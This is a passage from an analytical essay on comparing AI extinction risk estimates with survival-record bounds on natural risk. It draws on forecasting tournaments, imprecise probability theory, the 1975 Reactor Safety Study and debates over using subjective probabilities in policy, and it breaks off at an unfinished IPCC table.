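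Before *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight, the shuttle's flight record could not have shown whether the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per launch or the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right. The chance of 24 successes in a row is 79% at the engineers' figure and almost 100% at the managers', so the successes were only slight evidence for the managers' figure. The engineers based their estimate on their knowledge of the machine. Shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost with their crews, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' figure.

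This is a good example of expert judgement doing better than a short record of success. But some of the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had designed the part that failed, and later flights provided a check on the estimates. Price acknowledges that the link between experts and the technology is less direct for AI. There will also be no series of 135 attempts at superintelligence, with people surviving the failures, to check the estimates against. Price agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the difference is one of degree, but such a difference can be large enough to matter as much as one in kind, and they still disagree about whether governments should use the numbers.

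### Two coins

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but either way it adds weight, giving us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014).

Consider two coins. Someone has tossed the first 1,000 times and got 500 heads. Nobody has ever tossed the second, and it may be bent. With no reason to favour either side, a person would put the chance of heads at 50% for both. Now suppose that this person began by thinking every possible bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, Laplace's rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

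(h + 1) / (n + 2)

| Chance of heads | Coin tossed 1,000 times | Coin never tossed |
|---|---|---|
| On the next toss | 50% | 50% |
| After one more toss, which lands heads | 50.05% | 67% |
| After ten more tosses, all heads | 50.5% | 92% |
| On both of the next two tosses | 25% | 33% |

The standard theory treats the coins as equal for a single bet on heads. They differ in how much new evidence would change the probability, which philosophers call its *resilience*, and they also differ for bets on more than one toss.

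The estimates of natural and technological risk differ in how easily they change. With a flat prior, 2,000 centuries of survival give a natural risk of about 1 in 2,000 per century, and another century of survival would change that to 1 in 2,001. Estimates of AI risk can change by much more than that in an hour, as they did at the Harvard talk.

Many people treat the two coins differently even for one bet, as Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the opposite. These people seem to be avoiding unknown odds as such.

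Some philosophers think it is reasonable to prefer known odds and that a good theory of belief should allow for this preference. But people may be bringing to the urn a suspicion from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet with unknown odds may know something about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions experiments in which the preference was rarer than researchers usually assume. So Ellsberg's urn is good evidence that people notice the weight of evidence, but weaker evidence that they ought to pay to avoid unknown odds.

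### Does a credence have to be a single number?

*Imprecise probabilities* are one way to show the weight of evidence in the credence itself. A person has a set of probabilities instead of just one. For heads on the well-tested coin, the set contains only 50%, while for the coin that nobody has tossed, it contains everything from 0% to 100%.

The philosopher James Joyce argues that giving a range of probabilities is the right response to thin or ambiguous evidence, and not just a concession to people's limited powers of calculation. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against this view, but first illustrates it with an example. A stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics about such bags and no symmetry to appeal to, so it seems odd to insist that the chance of the next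 thing being toothpaste is 54%, and more natural to say something like 10% to 80%. Estimating the risk from AI is more like guessing what comes out of the bag than like predicting the toss of a well-tested coin.

Ranges also keep people from drawing definite predictions from ignorance. One version of the Doomsday argument treats a person's place in the order of human births as random. On that assumption, one can be 95% confident that the total number of humans ever born will be at most 20 times the number born so far. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) argues that such a prediction comes from representing ignorance with a single prior, and that using a set of priors avoids it.

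A set of priors can also be too wide. If the committee includes every possible prior, some members will be so sure that the untested coin favours heads that even 1,000 balanced tosses hardly change their estimates, and the range never narrows. The same would happen with natural risk if the set included people who were almost certain from the start that extinction rates were high. Someone who uses ranges therefore still has to exclude some priors by judgement before the survival record can narrow the range. A wide range is also ambiguous, because it can come from little evidence or from conflicting evidence.

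Elga's main argument is about money. Take any uncertain claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and two bets offered one after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a precise credence will always accept at least one, because A is worth taking if that credence is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But if someone's credence is 10% to 80%, some members of the committee favour each bet and some oppose it. The usual rules for imprecise credences allow them to turn down A and then B, and so miss out on a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

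One could avoid the loss by betting according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But a person who objects to an exact credence has just as much reason to object to exact betting odds. One could also say that turning down the first bet should narrow the range, making Bet B attractive. Elga replies that by the same logic, putting on a raincoat should make people more confident that it will rain. Elga also rejects rules that tell people to stick to a plan or to judge a series of choices as a whole, because they make whether to accept Bet B depend on an earlier offer that no longer affects the payoffs.

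The philosopher Isaac Levi, however, accepted that a rational person might turn down both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The example seems a weak reason to reject ranges altogether, since a person who knows that both bets are coming can take both. Carr (2019) prefers an alternative in which people with ambiguous evidence are uncertain which precise credence it supports.

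This dispute matters less than one might expect for comparing the risks, because the evidence doesn't single out 1 in 10 as the risk from AI on either view. If Joyce is right, the evidence supports only a range, and a single figure of 1 in 10 is more precise than the evidence warrants. If Elga is right, each person should have an exact credence, but Elga says people with the same evidence need not have the same one. Ord could then reasonably say 1 in 10 and a superforecaster 1 in 260.

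### What survives of the objection

The objection is wrong if it means that the two figures are different kinds of quantity, because anyone who uses the survival record to make a decision turns it into a credence. The evidence behind the figures is very unequal, though, at least for AI and to a lesser extent for engineered pandemics, and the objection is right if that is what it means. The figures can still be compared, but readers who see them side by side also need to know how strong the evidence for each one is.

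*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how risk analysts give a probability, or a range of them, together with a rating of the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. A range of 25% to 50% means that the analyst thinks the event is at least as likely as two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and at most as likely as heads in one toss. A careful and open assessment based on very little data would still be rated as weak knowledge, because the rating does not measure the quality of the work.

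Under that system, the upper limit on natural extinction risk would probably get a "strong" rating and any estimate of AI risk a "weak" one. Ord's total for natural risk would be harder to rate, because most of it is the risk of permanent collapse, about which the survival record provides little evidence. The evidence is therefore uneven even within the natural figure. The ratio between the natural and AI figures doesn't reflect any of these differences in evidence.

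## What the ratio can and cannot show

Suppose someone accepts that natural extinction risk is at most 1 in 1,000 over some period, and thinks the risk from AI over the same period is 1 in 100. They can conclude that AI is at least ten times as dangerous as natural risks. The ratio could be much larger, because natural risk might really be 1 in a billion, which would make the ratio ten million. Even the conclusion "at least ten" depends on the 1 in 100 estimate, which the limit on natural risk doesn't support.

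In general, if B is the upper limit on natural risk and T is the estimate of technological risk, then

risk ratio ≥ T / B

The survival record supplies B, the bound on natural risk, but T, the estimate of technological risk, has to come from another source. The record sets no lower limit on natural risk, so it sets no upper limit on the ratio of technological to natural risk.

### Dividing the estimates by the limits

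The 2022 forecasting tournament covered extinction by 2100, a period of 78 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' three main limits come to about 0.54%, 0.09% and 0.009% over that period. The table shows three median estimates of extinction risk from AI, each divided by each of these limits. The last row uses the answer the public gave when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages.

| Estimate for AI by 2100 | Near-certain limit for our species (0.54%) | Probable limit for our species (0.09%) | Probable limit for the genus (0.009%) |
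|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.7 | 4 | 42 |
| AI experts, 3% | 6 | 33 | 330 |
| Public, 1 in 30 million | 0.000006 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |

Each number is the smallest ratio of AI risk to natural risk that the limit allows. With the experts' median, AI is the greater risk whichever limit is used. With the superforecasters' median, the near-certain limit allows natural risk to be up to 1.4 times the risk from AI. When the number is below one, the survival record isn't enough to tell which risk is larger, because the true natural risk may be far below the limit.

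With the public's odds, even the strictest limit on natural risk is about 2,700 times as high as the estimate for AI. AI would be the greater risk only if natural risk were thousands of times lower than the survival record requires. If natural risk were as high as Ord's best guess of 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be over 2,000 times the estimated risk from AI.

The choice of limit changes the ratio by a factor of 60 at most, but the choice of AI estimate can change it far more. Hadshar lists published estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 that range from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%. Dividing these two figures by Ord's estimate of total natural risk gives ratios of 0.05 and 1,000.

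Estimates also vary widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 0.25% or less, under half the near-certain limit, and another quarter gave 12% or more, at least 22 times that limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI, almost exactly the probable limit on natural extinction for our species.

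New evidence about AI could raise the ratio. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 among the superforecasters who answered rose from 0.225% to 1%, nearly twice the near-certain limit. So a superforecaster who becomes confident that AGI is coming would probably rank AI above natural risk, even on the most cautious reading of the survival record.

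Evidence from outside the survival record could raise the ratio much further. If one estimates natural risk at one in a million per century, based on the five great mass extinctions, the superforecasters' median for AI is about 4,900 times as high and the experts' about 38,000 times. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% can therefore defend a ratio below one or in the thousands, depending on how they treat natural risk.

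### When the same people estimate both risks

The tournament also asked about extinction from non-human causes, so one can compare two forecasts from the same people in the same format. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for three dates.

| Extinction by | From AI | From non-human causes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 0.25 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 0.0014% | 21 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 0.0043% | 88 |

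The natural forecasts imply a nearly steady risk of about 1 in 2 million per year, roughly half the strictest upper limit based on human survival. The AI forecast for the period up to 2100 is 3,800 times the forecast for the period up to 2030. The same group therefore rated natural risk four times as high as AI risk up to 2030, but AI risk 88 times as high as natural risk up to 2100. The question on non-human causes excluded natural disease, for which a separate survey gave a median of 0.0018%. Including disease in the natural risk lowers the 2100 ratio to about 62.

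Ord and the superforecasters disagree on the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, although Hadshar writes that they differ on the size of AI, nuclear and natural risk but agree on the ratios between them. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war and 1,000 times his total for natural risks, while the superforecasters' estimate for AI is about five times their estimate for nuclear war.

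One can make the comparison for experts using their estimates of the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. A blog post by washparkprophet (2023), *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?*, gives the median estimate for non-human causes as 0.09% among experts and 0.05% among superforecasters. For AI, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The ratio of AI risk to natural risk is therefore about 130 for experts and 43 for superforecasters. The groups differ nearly sixfold on AI and less than twofold on natural risk, so most of their disagreement about the ratio comes from their AI estimates.

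Individuals disagreed about the risk of natural extinction much more than these medians suggest. Among participants who gave a nonzero answer, the middle 90% of forecasts were equivalent to between 2 in a billion and 1 in 7,800 per year. The top of that range is nearly twice the near-certain limit of 1 in 14,000, so some participants must have given the survival record little weight or not known about it.

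Even when the same people estimate both risks, they have better evidence about the natural one. The blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance of a giant eruption at the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to give a tiny number, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. If people guess at AI risk in this way but look up the natural risks, they could get a ratio of several hundred even if the two risks were equal. Superforecasters are probably better than the imagined friend at handling small probabilities, but they could use geological evidence to correct their estimates of natural risk and had nothing comparable for AI.

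The ratio between two judged risks may be steadier than the estimates themselves. When the organisers asked the public for odds, the median fell by a factor of 600,000 for extinction from AI and 750,000 for extinction from any cause, so AI's share of the total only moved from 40% to 50%. The share was 38% for superforecasters and 50% for experts. Medians from separate questions don't strictly combine like this, but the Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to do the same for nuclear weapons and biological risks. If a person's numbers are all too high by the same factor, the error cancels when one judged risk is divided by another, but not when a judged risk is divided by a measured limit.

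### Making the figures match

The two figures should describe the same outcome before they are compared as a ratio. The survival record bounds only the risk of extinction, while Ord's estimates also count permanent collapse and dystopia. Removing these would lower his estimates of both human-made and natural risk, perhaps lowering the natural one by a larger proportion. Suppose that extinction makes up half of Ord's AI risk but only a tenth of his natural risk. The ratio would rise from 1,000 to 5,000. If the shares were reversed, it would fall to 200.

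A smaller mismatch concerns the meaning of "extinction." The tournament counted any fall below 5,000 people as extinction, while the survival record shows only that the number of humans never reached zero. Our ancestors could have met the tournament's definition and still recovered. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a disputed theory that the population shrank drastically around the time of the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago.

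Dividing a best guess by a limit creates another mismatch. Ord's ratio of nearly 1,700 compares two best guesses. Keeping his 1 in 6 but replacing his natural total with the survival limits gives minimum ratios of about 1,450, 145 and 23. These are consistent with 1,700 but are weaker claims. A writer who cites the survival record as the evidence for natural risk and then quotes 1,700 is also relying on Ord's judgement that natural risk lies below the limit.

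When natural risk is very uncertain, a comparison of best guesses depends on whether we average the ratios or the risks. If the risk from AI is 1 in 10, and natural risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, the ratio is either 100 or 100,000, which averages to about 50,000. But the average natural risk is about 1 in 2,000, and dividing by that gives a ratio of only 200. The larger ratio comes almost entirely from the possibility that natural risk is negligible. The smaller ratio is a better guide to how much expected harm each risk contributes, because it compares the overall chances of the two catastrophes.

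The time periods must also match, and converting everything to a rate per century isn't always enough. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and the tournament's to 2100. The extra 20 years add about a quarter to a steady natural risk, but they could add a great deal or almost nothing to the risk from AI, depending on when the danger comes and whether people survive it. A ratio therefore needs a date, as the forecasts for 2030 and 2100 show.

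Finally, Ord's estimates for human-made risks allow for people responding to the danger. The survival record mostly describes people who could do nothing about asteroids or eruptions, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues deliberately ignored any protection from modern technology. One can compare the risks with human responses included on both sides or on neither. Ord's figure of 1 in 3 if people mostly carry on ignoring the risks is closer to a comparison without responses, and dividing it by his natural total gives about 3,300. His natural total also allows for some response, since his estimate for asteroids reflects decades of tracking them.

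Some of these corrections raise the ratio and others lower it, so we can't treat the published figure as a rough maximum or minimum.

### Kennedy's odds

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made a comparison of this kind themselves, to support their conclusion that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between a third and a half. They took the lower figure and supposed that 0.1% of nuclear wars would kill everyone through a *nuclear winter*, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years. That gives

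1/3 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00033

or about 1 in 3,000 for that year. This is more than four times the near-certain limit on natural risk and more than 250 times the strictest one.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1%, which the paper introduces with an "if" and doesn't defend. The table shows the result for other values.

| Share of nuclear wars that kill everyone | Extinction risk in 1962 | Compared with 1 in 14,000 | Compared with 1 in 87,000 | Compared with 1 in 870,000 |
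|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 3,000 | 4.8 times | 29 times | 290 times |
| 0.01% | 1 in 30,000 | 0.5 times | 2.9 times | 29 times |
| 0.001% | 1 in 300,000 | 0.05 times | 0.3 times | 2.9 times |

At 0.01%, the risk drops below the near-certain limit. It is hard to say which row is right. ÓhÉigeartaigh says research teams disagree about how much smoke a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, while another expects much milder effects. Neither result gives the chance that nobody would survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

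The calculation also compares one exceptionally dangerous year with an average over hundreds of thousands of years. If one year in 50 were as dangerous as 1962 and the rest carried no risk, the average would be about 1 in 150,000 per year even with the 0.1%. That is below both limits for our species but almost six times the limit for the genus.

The tournament's forecasts avoid this problem because they cover the whole period to 2100. The superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.074%, slightly below the probable limit on our species' natural extinction risk. The experts' median was 0.55%, about the same as the near-certain limit. So the experts' forecast supports the paper's conclusion fairly well, while the superforecasters' supports it only if combined with the record of the genus or other evidence that natural risk is low.

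Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' other example is climate change, for which they cite a "ballpark suggestion" of a 1% chance of 20 degrees of warming. That estimate is now out of date. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that the latest major UN climate assessment narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 degrees, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely. A new climate study could therefore change the paper's comparison substantially even if the bound on natural risk stayed the same.

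### Reactors and meteorites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, compared the calculated risk from nuclear power stations with natural risks and reached the opposite result, that the technology was much safer. The study explained that this risk had to be estimated because it couldn't be measured. About 50 commercial plants were running in the United States, and none had ever had an accident that released much radioactivity.

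The Reactor Safety Study used *event trees*, which start with a failure such as a burst pipe and trace what might follow, and *fault trees*, which start with a failed system and work back to its possible causes. It filled in the branches with failure rates for pumps, valves and human operators. It concluded that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt, and that most such accidents would kill nobody. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with other hazards.

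| Event in the United States | Yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 50 |
| Air crash | 1 in 2,000 |
| Meteorite | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The rows are based on very different evidence. The figures for hurricanes and earthquakes come from historical records, because both had killed people often enough. Nobody had seen a meteorite kill 1,000 people, so the meteorite figure had to be calculated, as did the figure for reactors.

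The reactor figure also left out most of the harm. It counted only deaths soon after an accident, on the grounds that comparable data did not exist on the long-term effects of other disasters. An accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor per year would probably kill fewer than ten people soon after it happened. According to another table in the summary, it would also cause about 170 cancers a year, most of them over a few decades.

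The study gave its reactor probabilities error bounds of about a factor of five in either direction. In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review this work. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but called the error bounds "greatly understated". The reviewers blamed poor data, faulty statistics and weak treatment of accidents in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems at once. The study had also ignored people's ability to improvise during an emergency, which would make its estimates too high. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low overall.

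In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. An industry reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study had probably overestimated the risk by a factor of 12. But it accepted the main criticism, that the error bars were too small, and found them too small by a factor of 13.

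Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the reactors' record could provide only an upper limit on the chance of a core melt. The largest commercial reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. With a relative likelihood of 0.1, the method behind the survival bound gives a limit of about 1 in 130 per reactor per year. The study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was some 150 times lower, and all of that difference came from modelling and judgement. The reviewers didn't object to judgement as such, noting that subjective betting odds on racehorses match the results remarkably well over many races. But there was no comparable series of core melts against which to check the study's estimate.

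The reviewers were harsher about the summary, which was the most widely read part of the study. It didn't stress the uncertainty enough, and they found that it had "lent itself to misuse" in arguments about reactor safety. A history published by the NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), describes their complaint about the summary's "soothing tones". Soon after the NRC accepted the criticism, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island melted part of a reactor's core. If American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, the study's rate implied only a 2% chance of a core melt. One accident can't show that the rate was wrong, but it made a reassuring comparison with meteorites much harder to defend.

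The accident at Three Mile Island also partly restored the reputation of the Reactor Safety Study, which had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of accidents. Both contributed to the accident. The study's ranking of dangers inside a reactor proved useful even though its estimate of the overall probability was doubtful. Errors that affected all the reactor estimates alike would have little effect on that ranking, but they would fully affect a comparison with the risk from meteorites.

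Ord was more open about uncertainty than the reactor study was, but his margin of a factor of three is narrower than the factor of five that Lewis's group rejected as too narrow for reactors, even though engineers could test a reactor's pumps and valves. If the totals for natural and human-made risk could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 17 to 100,000, with the human-made risk capped at 100%.

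### How readers react to a clear and a vague figure

Experiments published in 1995 by the psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky suggest that putting a guess beside a measurement can make the guess look less solid. Critics of the ratio worry about the opposite effect. Fox and Tversky asked people how much they would pay for a chance to win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black balls, and another held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People who priced both bets offered about $24 for the known bag and $15 for the unknown one. When separate groups each priced only one bet, both offered about $18.

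People value a vague bet less mainly when comparing it with a clearer one reminds them how little they know, an effect Fox and Tversky called *comparative ignorance*. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin later found in experiments that the gap in value between clear and vague bets shrank but did not disappear when separate groups judged each bet, so the comparison probably strengthens an existing dislike of vagueness.

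By analogy, a reader might take an estimate for AI less seriously when it appears next to a limit based on 200,000 years of survival than when it stands alone. The public's answers in odds fit this idea to some extent, since the organisers had just shown people precise figures for coins and lightning. But those answers could also be explained by *anchoring*, the tendency for a guess to move towards a number the person has just seen. In one experiment titotal describes, a spin of a roulette wheel influenced people's guesses about how many African countries belonged to the UN.

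The analogy with bets is limited because Fox and Tversky measured what people would pay for a prize, not how likely they thought they were to win it. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may avoid a vague bet but pay extra for protection against a vague danger. The comparison could therefore make a reader trust the AI estimate less but worry about AI more.

The way the comparison is presented probably also affects how readers judge the risk. Readers who see both figures, with a note on the evidence for each, can notice that one is vaguer, and may be too dismissive as a result. If they see only "a thousand times", they may be too trusting, because the ratio doesn't show which figure is uncertain. Researchers could test this by showing one group the AI estimate alone, another both estimates, and a third only the ratio, then asking all three how likely they think extinction from AI is and how much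 they would spend to prevent it.

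## Whether subjective estimates can be avoided

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One would halve the chance that an asteroid ends humanity this century. The other would cut the chance that AI does so by 1% of its current value. If the asteroid risk is Ord's 1 in a million, the asteroid programme removes a risk of 1 in 2 million. The AI programme removes the same amount if the risk from AI is 1 in 20,000. An official who picks the asteroid programme to lower the risk of extinction as much as possible is therefore acting as if the risk from AI is below 1 in 20,000, even if the official has never thought of a number.

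The main argument that subjective estimates can't be avoided is that anyone who divides money or attention between hazards treats some as more likely, or easier to reduce, than others. Ignoring a hazard is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the hazard is very unlikely or nobody can do much about it. An official who gives no number still relies on a judgement about the risk, but other people can't see or challenge it.

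However, it can be hard to infer the judgement from the choice. The official may have picked the asteroid programme because a law requires it, because it is popular with voters, or because they thought a cut of a hundredth in AI risk was too optimistic. The reply therefore applies only to people who say they are trying to reduce the risk.

Experts who refuse to give a probability sometimes turn out to have one. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes unpublished interviews in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. They disputed that this could ever happen, so Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and had them work out what such a disease would be like. They then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still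 called the event impossible, but now explained that public health measures would always stop it. It's hard to know how much of this the experts already believed and how much came from the questioning.

### Words in place of numbers

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

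Words are even less useful for small risks, because small probabilities can differ by much larger factors. American intelligence guidelines use "remote" for a chance of 1% to 5%, a range that includes the AI experts' median estimate of 3% for extinction. An astronomer might use the same word for a one-in-a-million chance of an asteroid strike.

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and considered this optimistic. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that experts were bewildered, and say that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist. That puts their own threshold for techno-optimism near 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700. The typical superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is about 25 times too high to meet it.

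Both sides can use this example. Without the number, nobody would have known how far Khan's optimism was from Narayanan and Kapoor's. But Narayanan and Kapoor think most people sort very small or large numbers into vague categories anyway, so policymakers turn an expert's number back into the vague fear it started as. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that experts also often defend vague wording on the grounds that precise figures bias decision-makers, although researchers had rarely tested this claim rigorously.

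Ord published numerical estimates because of the problems with describing risk in words. Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers let people follow how opinion changes. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after one news outlet ran a headline saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. These forecasts were useful even though the event had few close precedents, but the forecasters learned the outcome within weeks, which people forecasting AI risk can't expect.

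Hickman also imagines two people, one who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. They agree that they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%. Hickman argues that the size of each change shows who expected the attack.

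The first person's numbers don't fit together, however. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, already makes

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk this person started with. Hickman doesn't mention the slip, but it supports the case for numbers, because nobody could have found it if the two people had said "negligible" and "serious". Of course, someone can correct such a slip and still be badly wrong about AI.

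### Justifying restrictions to the public

Narayanan and Kapoor accept AI extinction forecasts as an academic activity and think they may help companies and other private decision makers. People can ignore a published forecast, but a government can force them to comply with its policies, so it owes them reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models for anyone to download and run. The people who would lose from the restriction are entitled to a reason for it, and an expert panel's estimate of 3% is a poor reason if the experts can't explain how they reached it.

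Courts follow a similar principle. In a standard example from legal philosophy, 950 of the 1,000 people at a show climbed the fence without paying, so there is a 95% chance that any one spectator did. But it seems unfair to fine someone on that basis alone. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives a case from foreign policy. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, told President Bush that a Syrian reactor was certainly part of a weapons programme. But analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme, so Hayden could offer this judgement only with "low confidence". Bush decided not to bomb the reactor.

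The argument that subjective estimates are unavoidable doesn't refute this objection, because an official may need such an estimate to choose between two programmes and still have no right to impose it on people who don't share it.

The objection is strongest against bans and other costly restrictions, and weaker against research grants or a duty to report accidents. Taxes are compulsory too, but governments routinely spend them on defence and scientific research whose benefits are a matter of judgement.

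Whether subjective estimates can be avoided also depends on who has the burden of proof, and better forecasts can't settle who should fairly have it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want restrictions, which makes unrestricted development the default. Drug regulators put it on the company, which must show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it. People who never agreed to run a risk from AI could reasonably ask for the same treatment, and the lack of evidence would then count against the developers.

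One reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. That claim requires comparing the risk with and without restrictions, which is the kind of estimate they call unreliable. Hickman replied similarly, asking how much they thought the risk would increase.

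This is a fair reply to that claim. But the argument about public justification doesn't need the claim, because someone can say that nobody knows how large the risk is and that governments shouldn't restrict people until somebody does. Also, although an unreliable estimate can be wrong in either direction, its unreliability is no reason to think it is as likely to be too low as too high.

### Does acting imply a single number?

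Some writers make the stronger claim that anyone who has a range of probabilities is committed to a single one. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue for this using the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave estimates ranging from 30% to 95% for the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama complained that this left him more confused and settled on about 50%.

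Friedman and Zeckhauser would average such answers, so a president who finds 40% and 80% equally plausible should act on 60%.

The 60% depends on giving both answers equal weight, and how much weight each deserves is a large part of the dispute about AI. The range between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% doesn't by itself imply any single estimate. Weighting the two equally gives 1.7%, giving nine-tenths of the weight to the superforecasters gives 0.6%, and giving nine-tenths to the experts gives 2.7%.

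One could instead infer a person's probability from their choices, as Ramsey and Savage proposed. But a single choice sets only a limit on that probability, as the choice between the asteroid and AI programmes did. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, a person would rather bet on drawing a red marble from an urn with 30 red marbles in 100 than on a foreign leader falling from power. That person thinks the leader has at most a 30% chance of falling. Repeating the offer with different urns narrows the range, and Friedman and Zeckhauser expect it to shrink to a single probability at which the person has no preference between the two bets.

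A person's choices may not reveal a single probability. Suppose someone can't choose between protection from AI and equally good protection from a danger with a known 2% chance. If their credence in the AI catastrophe were exactly 2%, they should prefer protection from the known danger once its chance rises to 3%. If they still can't choose, their choices show a range. Governments rarely face choices this simple, so a policy usually shows at most whether they treat a risk as above or below some threshold. That may be enough to choose between programmes. The superforecasters' and experts' medians are both far above the 1 in 20,000 in the opening example, so an official could trust either group and still prefer the AI programme. The public's answer of 1 in 30 million, given as odds, would favour the asteroid programme.

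The numbers did help Obama, because the gap between them led him to ask why they differed. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team had said 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, had said 60%. Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, whereas he had worked on the mistaken reports of weapons in Iraq and was wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama would not have learned this from an average of 78%.

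### Two scales instead of one

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has rules for reporting how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets them out.

The likelihood scale has seven terms, each with a range of probabilities. The table applies five of them to estimates of catastrophe from earlier sections and to Khan's. Because the ranges overlap, the table gives the term with the narrowest range that fits.

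| IPCC term | Probability | Estimates that fit |
|---|---|---|
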